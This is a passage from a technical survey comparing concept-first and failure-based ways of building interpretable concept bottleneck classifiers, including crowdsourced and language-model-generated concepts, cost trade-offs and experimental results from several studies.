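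Removing concepts improved PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that Post-hoc CBM had so few concepts that not enough remained after the misleading ones were removed. Deleting a concept for good reasons can therefore make a classifier worse until someone retrains it.

Ordinary retraining tended to bring back the same fault through different concepts. One bird model's main concepts had included "beach", "lake" and "forest", and retraining introduced "water" and "bamboo". The person had marked only concepts that the model was using at the time, and the list of available concepts contained other backgrounds. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class all described birds.

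CBDebug improved performance on the worst group in all four columns, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. The largest gain, for birds with Post-hoc CBM, is also the least certain, because results varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Weighting alone also did slightly better there than the full method. The gains on cats and dogs were small, but they were steadier with Post-hoc CBM, where the standard deviation was 1.3 points.

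Six computer science graduate students gave the feedback. Pairs who examined the same PIP-Net model agreed on 98% of concepts for birds and 82% for cats and dogs. For the named concepts of Post-hoc CBM, average agreement was only 51% for birds and 45% for cats and dogs. People can easily reject an image patch that shows leaves and no bird, but a word on a list may leave them unsure what the model detects or whether it is relevant. Retraining helped on average despite these disagreements, perhaps because most people caught the most damaging backgrounds.

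Removing a concept is also less precise than the feedback in ripple-down rules or discriminative feature feedback, because a person can only reject the concept for the whole task, not for one class, and can't supply a better one. When Enouen and Galhotra prepared the bird task, an existing list of concepts contained none that separated waterbirds from landbirds well, so a person who removed every misleading concept could have been left with a useless model. They added the bird attributes from CUB so that retraining could find better concepts.

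## Do failures or concepts give the better classifier for the effort?

A builder who lists concepts in advance needs labels for all of them, even if a handful would have been enough. The alternative is to wait for failures and do more work only when the classifier gets a case wrong, but then the builder has to put up with the mistakes and needs someone to notice them. Which approach takes less effort therefore depends mainly on how many mistakes the classifier makes before it is good enough, which is hard to know at the start.

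It is less clear which approach gives the more accurate classifier. In one small experiment, crowd workers came up with more useful concepts when they saw examples the classifier tended to get wrong. But the experiment didn't involve experts, who may not need that help if they can write a good list of concepts from experience.

### How the two approaches differ

| | Concept-first elicitation | Failure-based feedback |
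|---|---|---|
| What annotators must know | Which properties might matter anywhere in the task | Why one particular answer is wrong |
| Number of questions | Concepts × cases × votes | One per mistake, plus labels for any property that software can't detect |
| First usable classifier | After annotators have labelled the training cases | Almost at once, if somebody checks its answers |
| Reading the result | One list of concepts with their weights | Often a long series of exceptions |
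| Errors that stay hidden | Those caused by a property nobody thought of | Those that nobody notices |

A doctor giving failure-based feedback doesn't have to think of every relevant property, but she does have to recognise a wrong answer. Crowd workers who can judge the colour of a bird's wing could not catch a wrong species name unless the right one was already recorded.

The approaches also differ in how soon they become useful. Flock couldn't classify anything until workers had finished naming and labelling the concepts, whereas the pathology system PEIRS went into use with a tenth of its eventual rules. Starting that early works if a specialist reads every report anyway, but it would be dangerous for a classifier whose answers take effect unchecked.

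### At what point does waiting for mistakes cost more?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants software to pick out urgent complaints from its customers. It has 500 complaints with correct labels and a list of 20 concepts, such as "mentions an injury". Three workers judge each concept for each complaint, at one cent per judgement, so the concept labels cost

$$20 \times 500 \times 3 \times \$0.01 = \$300.$$

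This leaves out the cost of naming the concepts.

With failure-based feedback, a manager explains each mistake. If this takes two minutes of her time at \$90 an hour, each mistake costs \$3. Failure-based feedback is then cheaper for up to 99 mistakes, the costs are equal at 100, and the concept list is cheaper beyond that. In general, the order reverses at

$$M^* = \frac{k \, n \, v \, a}{b}$$

mistakes, for $k$ concepts, $n$ cases, $v$ votes, a price of $a$ per judgement and a cost of $b$ per mistake. In the component model of discriminative feature feedback, a task with ten groups leads to at most 90 mistakes, which is below this threshold. With eleven groups the limit is 110, so the concept list could be cheaper.

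A mistake often costs more than the time it takes to explain it.

| Situation | Cost per mistake | Concept list is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes come to light anyway, and software can detect the property | \$3 | 101 mistakes |
| Someone has to read new complaints to find mistakes | \$7 | 43 mistakes |
| Workers have to label every property the manager names | \$18 | 17 mistakes |

The second row assumes that the classifier gets 5% of new complaints wrong and that checking one costs 20 cents. Someone has to check 20 complaints on average to find a mistake, which adds \$4. If the error rate falls to 1%, it takes 100 complaints and \$20. So mistakes become more expensive to find as the classifier improves.

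In the third row, the manager names properties such as "sounds frightened", which software can't look up, so workers have to judge all 500 complaints for each new property, which costs \$15 per property. Failure-based feedback then saves money only if it needs fewer concepts than the list contains.

Concepts compare less well with failures if only specialists can label them. A radiologist who earns \$90 an hour and takes three seconds per judgement costs 7.5 cents per judgement. Even with one vote per judgement, labelling 20 concepts on 500 x-rays would cost \$750, as much as explaining 250 mistakes at \$3 each.

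These calculations ignore accuracy. After 100 explained mistakes, the classifier could be better or worse than one built from the 20 concepts.

### Showing workers the hard examples

Flock starts with random pairs of examples. Zou and colleagues choose examples according to the concepts workers have already named, regardless of whether a classifier labels those examples correctly. *AdaFlock*, by Takahama, Baba and colleagues, chooses examples according to the classifier's errors. The idea comes from AdaBoost, a standard algorithm that combines many weak classifiers and trains each new one with extra weight on the examples the earlier ones got wrong.

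AdaFlock works in rounds:

1. All training examples start with the same weight.
2. The software draws examples at random and keeps each one with a probability equal to its weight, until it has enough from both classes.
3. Workers compare the two groups and write yes/no questions that separate them, such as whether a painting shows the sky.
4. Workers answer the new questions for every training example.
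5. The software trains a classifier, such as a decision tree, on the new concepts and adds it to a weighted vote with the classifiers from earlier rounds.
6. It raises the weights of examples that the combined classifier gets wrong, lowers the others, and returns to step 2.

The labels $y$ are +1 and −1. If the new classifier $h_t$ gets a share $r$ of the weighted examples right, its vote counts for

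$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{r}{1-r},$$

and the combined score is $H(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$. The next weight of an example is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y H(x)}}.$$

For instance, a first classifier that is right on 70% of the weighted examples gets a vote of 0.42. Each example it gets right then has a weight of 0.40, and each one it gets wrong has a weight of 0.60. If the next two classifiers are equally accurate, the weight of an example that all three get wrong rises to 0.78, while the weight of one that all three get right falls to 0.22. The software is then about three and a half times as likely to show workers the first example as the second.

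Takahama and colleagues tested this on two tasks, telling Monet's paintings from Sisley's and telling spontaneous smiles from posed ones on video. Each task had 200 training and 200 test examples, split equally between the classes. AdaFlock collected ten concepts in each of ten rounds. The main comparison was with AdaBoost trained on 100 concepts that workers supplied in a single batch. The table shows test accuracy.

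| Method | Paintings | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Workers guess the label | 56.0% | 72.0% |
| AdaBoost with compressed colour values | 65.0% | – |
| 100 concepts in one batch | 75.5% | 71.5% |
| AdaFlock, 100 concepts in ten rounds | 82.0% | 78.0% |

AdaFlock matched the batch's accuracy after two or three rounds, with only 20 or 30 concepts. If the builder stopped there, workers would label less than a third as many concepts. Accuracy then kept rising gradually, with some jumps. In the fifth round on paintings, a worker asked whether the painting showed the ground, which is a useful sign of a Sisley, and test accuracy rose by 10%. In the seventh round on smiles, a question about whether the smile was short helped identify posed smiles and added 8%.

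Takahama and colleagues take these jumps as a sign that workers found the concepts because they were looking at hard examples. That is plausible, but a different group of workers might have mentioned the ground in the first round. AdaFlock also beat the batch by only 13 test examples on each task. A gain that small could be luck on one task, though luck is less likely to explain the same gain on both.

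### One error or a set of errors?

In *FeatureInsight*, Brooks, Lee and colleagues studied how best to show errors to people trying to think of new concepts. Their tool helps people build text classifiers from "dictionaries", groups of related words that each count as one concept. A dictionary of musical instruments might contain "piano", "cello" and "oboe".

Their controlled experiment compared visual summaries with the raw documents, and sets of misclassified documents with single ones. Summaries significantly improved people's ideas for new concepts, especially for sets of errors. People preferred sets to single documents only when they had summaries, probably because a set shows what several errors have in common, but finding it is tedious without a summary.

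Neither AdaFlock nor FeatureInsight tested the two approaches directly, by having some experts list concepts in advance and others explain mistakes on the same task for the same number of hours. AdaFlock chose examples based on the classifier's errors but asked workers only how the groups differed, and FeatureInsight compared different ways of looking at errors. Together they support the narrower conclusion that people who find concepts by looking at examples should see the ones the classifier gets wrong, preferably several at once with a summary. A specialist who already knows the standard signs of a disease might gain much less from seeing these errors.

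### Mistakes that nobody notices

Failure-based feedback can't begin until someone finds a failure, and the most serious ones can be extremely hard to find. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, worked with a classifier that looked for hate speech on web pages so that companies could avoid advertising there. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. If the classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, the number of random pages a person has to check to find one hateful page that it missed is about

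$$\frac{1}{0.001 \times 0.05} = 20{,}000.$$

Along the way she would find about 1,000 harmless pages the classifier had flagged. She could save time by checking only pages with scores near the cut-off, but she would then miss every error the classifier made with high confidence.

Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid workers on Mechanical Turk to look for the classifier's errors. Workers earned a cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong, with the highest payments for the most confident errors. In an early version, workers mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for finding hate speech that the classifier had missed.

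The hate speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted. The usual check, a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores, found errors in 9% of pages. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had given an offensive page a 100% probability of being harmless.

The comparison probably overstates how efficiently the workers found errors. They saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so they could try several pages and send only the promising ones. Attenberg and colleagues counted errors per submitted page rather than per hour of searching.

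The errors also formed patterns. A new classifier trained only on the pages workers had found could separate offensive pages from harmless ones fairly well, which would be impossible if the errors had nothing in common. A single new concept might therefore fix many of them, although Attenberg and colleagues don't settle how best to use such errors to repair the classifier.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a way to give workers more guidance. Software learns readable rules that approximate the classifier's most confident predictions, and workers try to find counterexamples. If one rule were "pages about cooking are harmless", a worker could look for a hateful recipe blog.

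Concept lists don't prevent confident errors either. Attenberg and colleagues came across pages expressing hatred of dwarves, and someone listing types of hate speech from memory could easily leave that out. But a list can cover a known danger before the classifier makes a mistake. A doctor who knows that penicillin can kill allergic patients shouldn't have to wait for the classifier to recommend it to one of them before adding the allergy to the list.

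### Can anyone still read the result?

Corrections can accumulate into a model too long to read, such as the commercial set of about 16,000 ripple-down rules. A pathologist can still follow the few rules behind a single comment, but she can't look over the whole model and notice what is missing, as she could with a list of 20 concepts. AdaFlock's model is also fairly complicated, since ten classifiers vote and each has ten concepts of its own.

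Failure-based feedback can also produce new concepts that the entire classifier can use. This kept the model short in *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (Jandot, Simard and colleagues, 2016), which built one classifier to recognise web pages about health and another for pages about music. The music classifier began with a dictionary of three obvious words: "music", "musician" and "musical". The researchers then labelled pages, and whenever the classifier got a training page wrong because a concept was missing, they added a dictionary or extended an existing one.

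They made 27 dictionaries for health in 2.4 hours and 24 for music in 1.7 hours, and spent more than half of that time labelling pages. They then trained classifiers with different kinds of concept on the same 300 pages and tested them on about 141,000 others. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading because a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 96% of the time.

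| What the classifier uses | Health | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Dictionaries | 0.864 | 0.941 |
| Dictionaries with context | 0.951 | 0.967 |

Even after compression, the classifiers based on individual words had about 7,000 weights each. The dictionary classifiers had one weight per dictionary, so a person could read all of them in a minute or two. Jandot and colleagues had selected the training pages to improve the individual-word classifier, which gave it an advantage.

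The most accurate dictionaries, however, are slightly less readable than they look. A plain dictionary of months counts the "may" in "may I help you" as a month. The version with context uses the surrounding words to estimate whether "may" is a month, but it also counts words outside the dictionary that appear in similar surroundings, so the list of words no longer fully defines the concept. The plain version, which anyone can check, scored well below individual words on health pages.

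### Concepts that fit only the error

A concept that someone adds to fix a few mistakes may be useless elsewhere. To avoid this, Jandot and colleagues recommend choosing concepts broader than the error. For example, if the classifier misclassifies a page about a piano, the person should add a dictionary of musical instruments. Their software can suggest words for the dictionary. Given "piano", "guitar", "sax" and "bass", it proposed words such as "cello", "tuba" and "oboe".

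Jandot and colleagues argue that such concepts are unlikely to overfit because people add them only when necessary. This limits the number of concepts but doesn't guarantee that each one is sound. For example, "yellow shirt" would also fix an error if the misclassified photograph happened to show one. A better safeguard is to test each new concept on labelled cases that nobody looked at when choosing it.

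Some mistakes have nothing to do with a missing concept. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proves that four causes cover every possible error:

- someone gave a training case the wrong label
- the concepts, or the type of classifier that combines them, can't separate the cases
- the learning algorithm failed to find a solution that would have fitted the training cases
- the training data lacked a case that would have taught the classifier the right answer.

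Software can check for the last cause by adding the misclassified case to the training data with its correct label and retraining. If the classifier then gets the case right, nobody needs to think of a concept. A builder can rule out the third cause by choosing an algorithm that always fits the training data when a fit exists.

It generally takes a person to tell a wrong label from a missing concept. Suppose two photographs, one labelled hawk and the other owl, have the same values for all three concepts in the earlier bird classifier. The classifier may lack a concept for the owl's face, or both birds may be hawks and someone mislabelled one. Meek suggests showing people the smallest set of labelled cases that the classifier can't get entirely right, which here is just the two photographs. Without this check, an expert might invent a concept to explain a labelling mistake.

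The harm from an unnecessary concept depends on the learning algorithm. Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016), in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*, calculate how many labelled cases a perfect teacher would need. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar case it has seen. One badly chosen concept can change which cases count as similar, and there is no general limit on how many more labelled cases the teacher then needs. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted concept values, needs at most $d+1$ well-chosen labelled cases if its $d$ concepts are sufficient for the task, so an extra concept raises that limit by only one.

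### What a list written in advance gets wrong

The main weakness of asking people for concepts first is that they can't remember every relevant one. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) consider it unrealistic to ask for an exhaustive list, especially when the concepts are rare and hard to recall. A doctor who hasn't seen a penicillin allergy in a year may forget to list it.

People may also spend effort on labels that turn out to be useless, such as those for the dermatologists' concepts that were too rare for Furby and colleagues to use. The concepts may also rest on wrong assumptions about the data. Jandot and colleagues preferred to alternate between defining dictionaries and labelling pages, instead of defining all the dictionaries first, so that they could reconsider their choices as they saw more pages.

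These objections are weaker if a field already has a standard list of concepts, as radiology does for grading arthritis. Concept labels can also be reused in other classifiers. A "black wings" label helps identify many bird species, including ones that nobody had in mind when labelling the photographs, whereas an exception to one thyroid rule helps only with cases that reach that rule.

There is also a theoretical argument for letting teachers add concepts before the classifier makes errors. Meek and colleagues compare a teacher who can add a concept at any time with one who can add it only after an error on the training data. For a linear classifier that needs ten concepts, the first teacher has to label at most 11 cases and the second at most 22. The second may need 11 cases to produce the errors that allow her to add concepts, and 11 more to teach the classifier how to use them. Once the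 errors stop, she can't add another concept, even if it would make the classifier easier to teach.

Both figures are upper limits that assume a teacher who knows exactly which concepts and cases to choose. Meek and colleagues conclude that such a teacher has no reason to prefer waiting for errors. A teacher who often picks poor concepts, or who thinks of good ones only when looking at an error, might still do better by waiting.

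### Starting with a list and repairing it

Many builders could start with the concepts that come to mind easily, then use the classifier's errors to find what is missing. Jandot and colleagues did this with their three words about music, and Flock's second stage adds concepts where the first ones work badly. Cheng and Bernstein also propose using workers only for the kinds of example that ready-made machine features can't classify, to avoid paying for human judgement where those features are good enough.

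Concepts can also help people find errors in the first place. In Suh and colleagues' tool, AnchorViz, a person chooses a few examples of a concept as an "anchor", and the display arranges other items by their similarity to it. Someone building a recipe classifier could make an anchor from several soup recipes. If the classifier labels an item near the anchor "not a recipe", that item stands out, even if the classifier was completely confident. Sixteen people tested an early version, and the items that anchors highlighted were more likely to be errors caused by a missing concept.

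In the complaints example, the company could label five obvious concepts for \$75 and spend the other \$225 on 75 explained mistakes, if software could detect the properties the manager named. It might spend much less if five concepts were nearly enough. It is uncertain whether combining the two reduces the total work. Jandot and colleagues, who worked in this way, say it "remains to be seen" whether it makes labelling more efficient.

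## Can language models name or label the concepts instead?

Flock pays people to suggest concepts and to judge them for every new input. A language model can do either job for cents, but it may suggest concepts that are false or impossible to see, and its judgments of a sensibly named concept may measure something else.

### People name, a model labels

In *Model Sketching* (2023), someone building a classifier for offensive posts writes down concepts such as "profanity", "racism" and "sarcasm", and a pretrained model scores posts for them without labelled examples. The builder combines the scores into a rough classifier, then changes the concepts and tries again. When seventeen machine-learning practitioners tested the method, it shifted their attention from technical details to what the classifier should consider. They tried a wider range of designs and found gaps in how they had defined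 the problem, in a fraction of the usual time.

That result is about how people design classifiers, and quick labels could help with design even if many were wrong. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of labels from GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images. GPT-4.1 marked 293 of the bird attributes that people had named for CUB as present or absent in 25 photographs each. Given only the attribute's name, it agreed with the crowd workers' labels 65.9% of the time. Adding 25 photographs that showed the attribute raised agreement to 69.5%, and also showing the test photographs one at a time instead of in a grid raised it to 74.0%.

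The example photographs probably helped because a phrase like "long tail" doesn't specify how long. Not every disagreement is GPT-4.1's mistake, since each CUB photograph has labels from only one non-expert.

De Santis and colleagues paid about 14 cents to label one concept on roughly 1,000 images in grids of 25. Having three workers label each image would cost \$30 at Flock's rates. Submitting the images one at a time would take 25 times as many requests and raise the cost to about \$3.50, which is still far less than paying people. For a dataset the size of ImageNet, with over a million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, the total would rise from \$370 to \$9,250.

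### A model names, people check

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, the best-known early attempt to replace people in naming concepts. The team prompted GPT-3 with requests such as "describe what the axolotl looks like" and collected 500 sentences for each class. A second language model cut the sentences into short phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest". The software then removed class names, since a concept called "hen" would give away the answer.

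This leaves far too many phrases, so LaBo picks 50 per class. For class $y$ with candidate phrases $S_y$, it looks for the selection $C_y$ that maximises

$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{c' \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(c', c).$$

$D(c)$ is high if the phrase matches images of only a few classes, and $\phi$ measures how similar two phrases are. The first sum favours distinctive phrases. The second requires every candidate to resemble a chosen phrase, which prevents LaBo from choosing fifty versions of "red comb". CLIP scores each image against the chosen phrases, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the scores. For each class, the classifier starts training with extra weight on the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that class.

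With one labelled image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy across 11 datasets, while a linear classifier that used CLIP's image values directly averaged 51.7%. GPT-3's descriptions compensated for the lack of examples, much as Lampert and colleagues' table of animals and attributes did. With all the training images, LaBo did slightly worse than the linear classifier, at 85.7% compared with 87.4%.

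With plenty of labelled images, the quality of the concepts hardly affected accuracy. Choosing phrases at random lowered accuracy by less than a point. On ImageNet, a version of GPT-3 with about one-sixtieth as many parameters did just as well as the full one. High accuracy in this setting is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are good.

Yang and colleagues therefore had 477 Mechanical Turk workers check the concepts, collecting three judgements per concept. They sampled 20 classes per dataset and took the five phrases with the largest weights for each class. To check whether a phrase was true of its class, they showed workers ten photographs of the class and asked them to pick the ones the phrase described. To check whether CLIP could find the concept, they did the same with the ten images that CLIP scored highest for the phrase. Each set included two unrelated images to catch careless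 answers.

On average, workers picked 24% of the photographs of the class and 14% of CLIP's top images. At least two of the three workers marked 4.8% of the phrases as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they didn't know, so about 23% were invalid.

Yang and colleagues consider the concepts largely understandable, visual and factual, but the first two figures are low even if some true properties were hidden from view. Some phrases were wrong. GPT-3 gave the dandelion's scientific name for the Barberton daisy, and described the horned lark as having a horn on each side of its head, when the bird has only small tufts of feathers. Newer language models probably make fewer such mistakes, but better names would not fix the second problem, that most of CLIP's top images didn't show the concept.

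### Why a high score need not mean the concept is present

CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, all with the same number of entries. It is trained to bring the lists for an image and its caption close together. A concept's score for an image is the cosine similarity between the concept's list and the image's list. If each list is scaled so that its squares sum to 1, this is calculated by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results.

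Real lists have hundreds of numbers without clear meanings. Suppose a list had only three numbers, standing for "bird", "yellow" and "dark", and the phrase "yellow beak" had the values $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$.

| Photograph | Bird | Yellow | Dark | Similarity to "yellow beak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird with a yellow beak | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Crow | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

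The score measures how well the whole picture matches the phrase, and a beak is a small part of the picture. The crow's beak is black, yet the crow scores close to the blackbird because most of the score comes from the picture showing a bird. The banana has no beak, and its score isn't much lower.

LaBo's selection step may make this worse. With randomly selected phrases, workers found the concept in 22.5% of CLIP's top images, compared with 14.1% for the distinctive phrases LaBo normally selects. Yang and colleagues suggest that CLIP has more trouble with specific descriptions.

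A classifier can still be accurate with scores like these, because a large number of them identify an image whatever the phrases mean. It is like locating a ship by its distance from many landmarks, which works just as well if the landmarks have the wrong names. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how far this can go. In several popular designs, the concept predictor multiplies the image's values $f(x)$ by a table of weights $W_c$, and the label predictor multiplies the result by another table $W_f$. The two steps amount to one:

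$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x).$$

With enough concepts, training can produce almost any $W$, so the classifier can behave as if the bottleneck weren't there. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. Both versions were still more than 85% accurate on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, although the second version's explanations would have given "jurisprudentes" as a reason for identifying some animal.

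To fix this, they put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor so that the two tables no longer merge into one. Using random strings as concepts then lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points. But the classifier scored about 85% with sensible concepts, so it must still have scored around 60% with random strings, where guessing would give 1%. The change makes accuracy depend on the concepts, but it doesn't ensure that the concept scores mean what the names suggest.

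Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to test a concept list before training. The test takes the 100 concepts that best match an image, converts their scores into shares that add up to 1, and calculates the entropy of those shares. If all 100 concepts matched equally well, the entropy would be $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. A good list should score lower, because only some of its concepts apply to each image.

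| Concept list | Entropy | Same as an even spread over |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, GPT-3's concepts | 3.66 | 39 concepts |
| ImageNet photographs, Roman law | 4.50 | 90 concepts |
| Birds, attributes named by people | 4.31 | 74 concepts |
| Birds, Roman law | 4.49 | 89 concepts |

The list that people made for birds scores only a little better than one about Roman law. Its attributes describe birds well, so the more likely explanation is that the vision-language model can't tell a rufous belly from a red one. A poor score can therefore result from poor concepts or from a model that can't recognize them in images, and Tapli and colleagues warn that a list has to be tested separately for each vision-language model.

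### Naming what a network has already learned

A language model asked about a class may list properties that the photographs don't show. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models had suggested "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Their own method names the patterns used by a network that already classifies the images well. Parikh and Grauman also had the machine find patterns first, but they asked people to name them.

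The patterns come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's internal values as a list in which nearly every entry is zero for any given image. Ideally, each entry responds to one recognisable thing. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and writes a short name for the difference. It then labels up to about 1,000 images by whether the name applies. De Santis and colleagues train a new concept predictor on those labels instead of using the entry itself as the concept, because the name is only a guess about what the entry detects.

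The table shows the accuracy of each method when about five concepts account for at least 95% of a decision.

| Method | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Concepts from the network, labelled by GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Language model's list, labelled by an object detector | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Language model's list, matched through CLIP | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

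Concepts drawn from the network did best on all three tasks. Some of the advantage may come from better labels, because GPT-4.1 probably judges skin images better than the object detector does. De Santis and colleagues didn't test a list written by dermatologists with the same labelling, so the table can't show whether the network's concepts are better than an expert's.

The names can also be wrong. Some of the concepts for ordinary moles were about skin tone, probably because the software had highlighted the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting.

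The same paper shows how automatic labelling can leak the answer. In the original version of the object-detector method, a language model assigns each concept to certain classes, and the detector looks for it only in images of those classes. A concept's label then reveals the class, just as CUB's species-level labels do. With this labelling, De Santis and colleagues nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy using nonsense concepts like "bird pizza", with only one or two concepts per prediction. In the version shown in the table, the detector looks for every concept in every image, and accuracy fell sharply for real and nonsense concepts alike.

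### Weighing a language model's guesses against the data

A language model's first list of concepts is a guess about which ones matter, and labelled cases can correct it. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) uses a language model to propose concepts during a Bayesian search. Each concept is a question about the input, such as "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?" A logistic regression predicts the label from the answers to a fixed number $K$ of these questions.

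By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of concepts $\vec{c}$ given the labelled data $D$ satisfies

$$P(\vec{c} \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \vec{c})\, P(\vec{c}).$$

The language model supplies the last factor, the prior, which is how plausible the set is before anyone looks at the data. The other factor measures how well the set explains the labels. Suppose the prior makes "elderly" three times as plausible as "uses a walking frame", but "uses a walking frame" explains the labels twice as well. The odds are then 3 to 2 in favour of "elderly". With enough additional data favouring "uses a walking frame", it would become the more probable concept.

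Flock divides the work similarly, with people suggesting concepts and the weights learned from labelled examples. A Bayesian search also shows when the data support two sets of concepts about equally well, a situation that Brown and colleagues left to an expert. But the search can't select a concept that the language model never proposes, however much data it has.

### Learning from failures without a human teacher

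In AdaFlock, people suggest new concepts after looking at examples the classifier tends to get wrong. Software can now do a version of this without people. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 text method that prompts a language model for concepts using misclassified examples. The paper's own method uses a second classifier, an ordinary network with no bottleneck, as the teacher. It counts a case as a failure when the concept bottleneck's prediction differs from the teacher's.

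The possible concepts are the unnamed entries of a sparse autoencoder. Each round has four steps:

1. The software fits the current concepts to the teacher's outputs and records what they fail to explain, called the residual $R$.
2. It takes the inputs with the largest residuals and finds the parts that influence the teacher but that no current concept responds to.
3. It shortlists concepts that are active in those parts and adds the one with the highest score $s_j$.
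4. It retrains the bottleneck on the longer list.

If $\mathbf{c}_j$ lists the values of concept $j$ on every input, its score is essentially

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j \rVert}.$$

In an invented example with four photographs, two show chainsaws, one shows a petrol pump and one shows a parachute. The bottleneck's score for "chainsaw" is below the teacher's by 0.6 and 0.4 on the chainsaws and above it by 0.5 on each of the others, so the residuals are 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5. A concept that is active on just the two chainsaws scores $1.0/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, while one for metal, which is also active on the pump, scores $0.5/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.29$, so the software adds the first. In a real run on ten kinds of object, round 11 added a concept for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres,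 which helped with golf balls.

On six image datasets, the bottleneck matched the teacher, beat it, or came within two points of it. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a classifier with access to the whole autoencoder. Stammer and colleagues also compared choosing concepts to fix failures with choosing them at random, which Cheng and Bernstein didn't do for Flock. Random selection used 231 concepts on average and ended 2.1 points below the teacher, while the full method used 145 and ended 0.4 points below. This is good evidence that failures help identify missing concepts, at least when a machine chooses them.

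Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that matching the teacher is a different goal from being right. If the teacher recognises waterbirds by the water, the bottleneck will acquire a concept for water. If the teacher has never learned that a penicillin allergy matters, no round will uncover the allergy, whereas a doctor would notice the dangerous prescription at once. A poor teacher can also end the search too early. When the teacher sorted sentences from medical abstracts little better than chance, the method stopped at about 23 concepts and 44% accuracy, while a classifier with access to thousands of concepts reached 71%.

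Naming comes last, once the list is final. Stammer and colleagues automate it but say a person should still check the names. This is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. The person checking the names may also notice the water.

### Which concept caused the error?

A person's explanation of a mistake also shows which part of the classifier to repair. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, Yu and Zhao (2026) find the faulty part automatically. A large language model lists the yes/no concepts it would check for a task and which concepts depend on which others, then labels texts with all of the concepts. A much smaller student model learns one predictor for each concept. For a restaurant review, the student might judge the food and the service, combine these into an overall impression, and predict the rating from that.

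Suppose the service predictor misses a complaint about waiting. The overall impression will then be wrong too, though its own predictor did nothing wrong with the information it received. To separate the two, the software first corrects everything a predictor depends on and measures the remaining error in the label. It then corrects the predictor's own output as well and measures how much further the error falls. With invented figures for the loss, which starts at 0.50:

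| Predictor | Loss after correcting its inputs | Loss after also correcting its output | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Service | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Overall impression | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The software retrains only the predictors that add the most error, in this case the one for service. In experiments on eight text datasets, removing this targeted retraining lowered accuracy more than removing any other part of the method. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on Yelp reviews and 4.3 points on a task using hospital records. The language model also writes extra training texts for the concepts being retrained, so some of the benefit may come from those.

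The "correct" values are the language model's own answers, so if it mislabels a concept, the repair trains the student to make the same mistake. Yu and Zhao try to filter out concepts that the language model labels inconsistently by dropping those whose labels look like coin tosses. This filter is crude because it can also drop a clear concept that applies to half the texts. Yu and Zhao also say that clinical use would require experts to review both the concepts and individual predictions.

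### How do the model's concepts compare with people's?

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparisons. On ImageNet, they replaced GPT-3's phrases with text people had written for Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database. On birds, they compared LaBo with an earlier system that used descriptions experts had designed.

| Task and training images | Concepts written by people | Concepts written by GPT-3 |
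|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one per class | 48.8% (Wikipedia), 49.4% (WordNet) | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, all | 84.1% (Wikipedia), 83.9% (WordNet) | 84.0% |
| Birds, one per class | 13.6% (experts) | 35.1% |
| Birds, all | 52.6% (experts) | 71.8% |

GPT-3's phrases did about as well as those from Wikipedia and the dictionary. Workers also judged GPT-3's phrases truer of the ImageNet classes and easier to see, although Wikipedia wasn't written to help classifiers.

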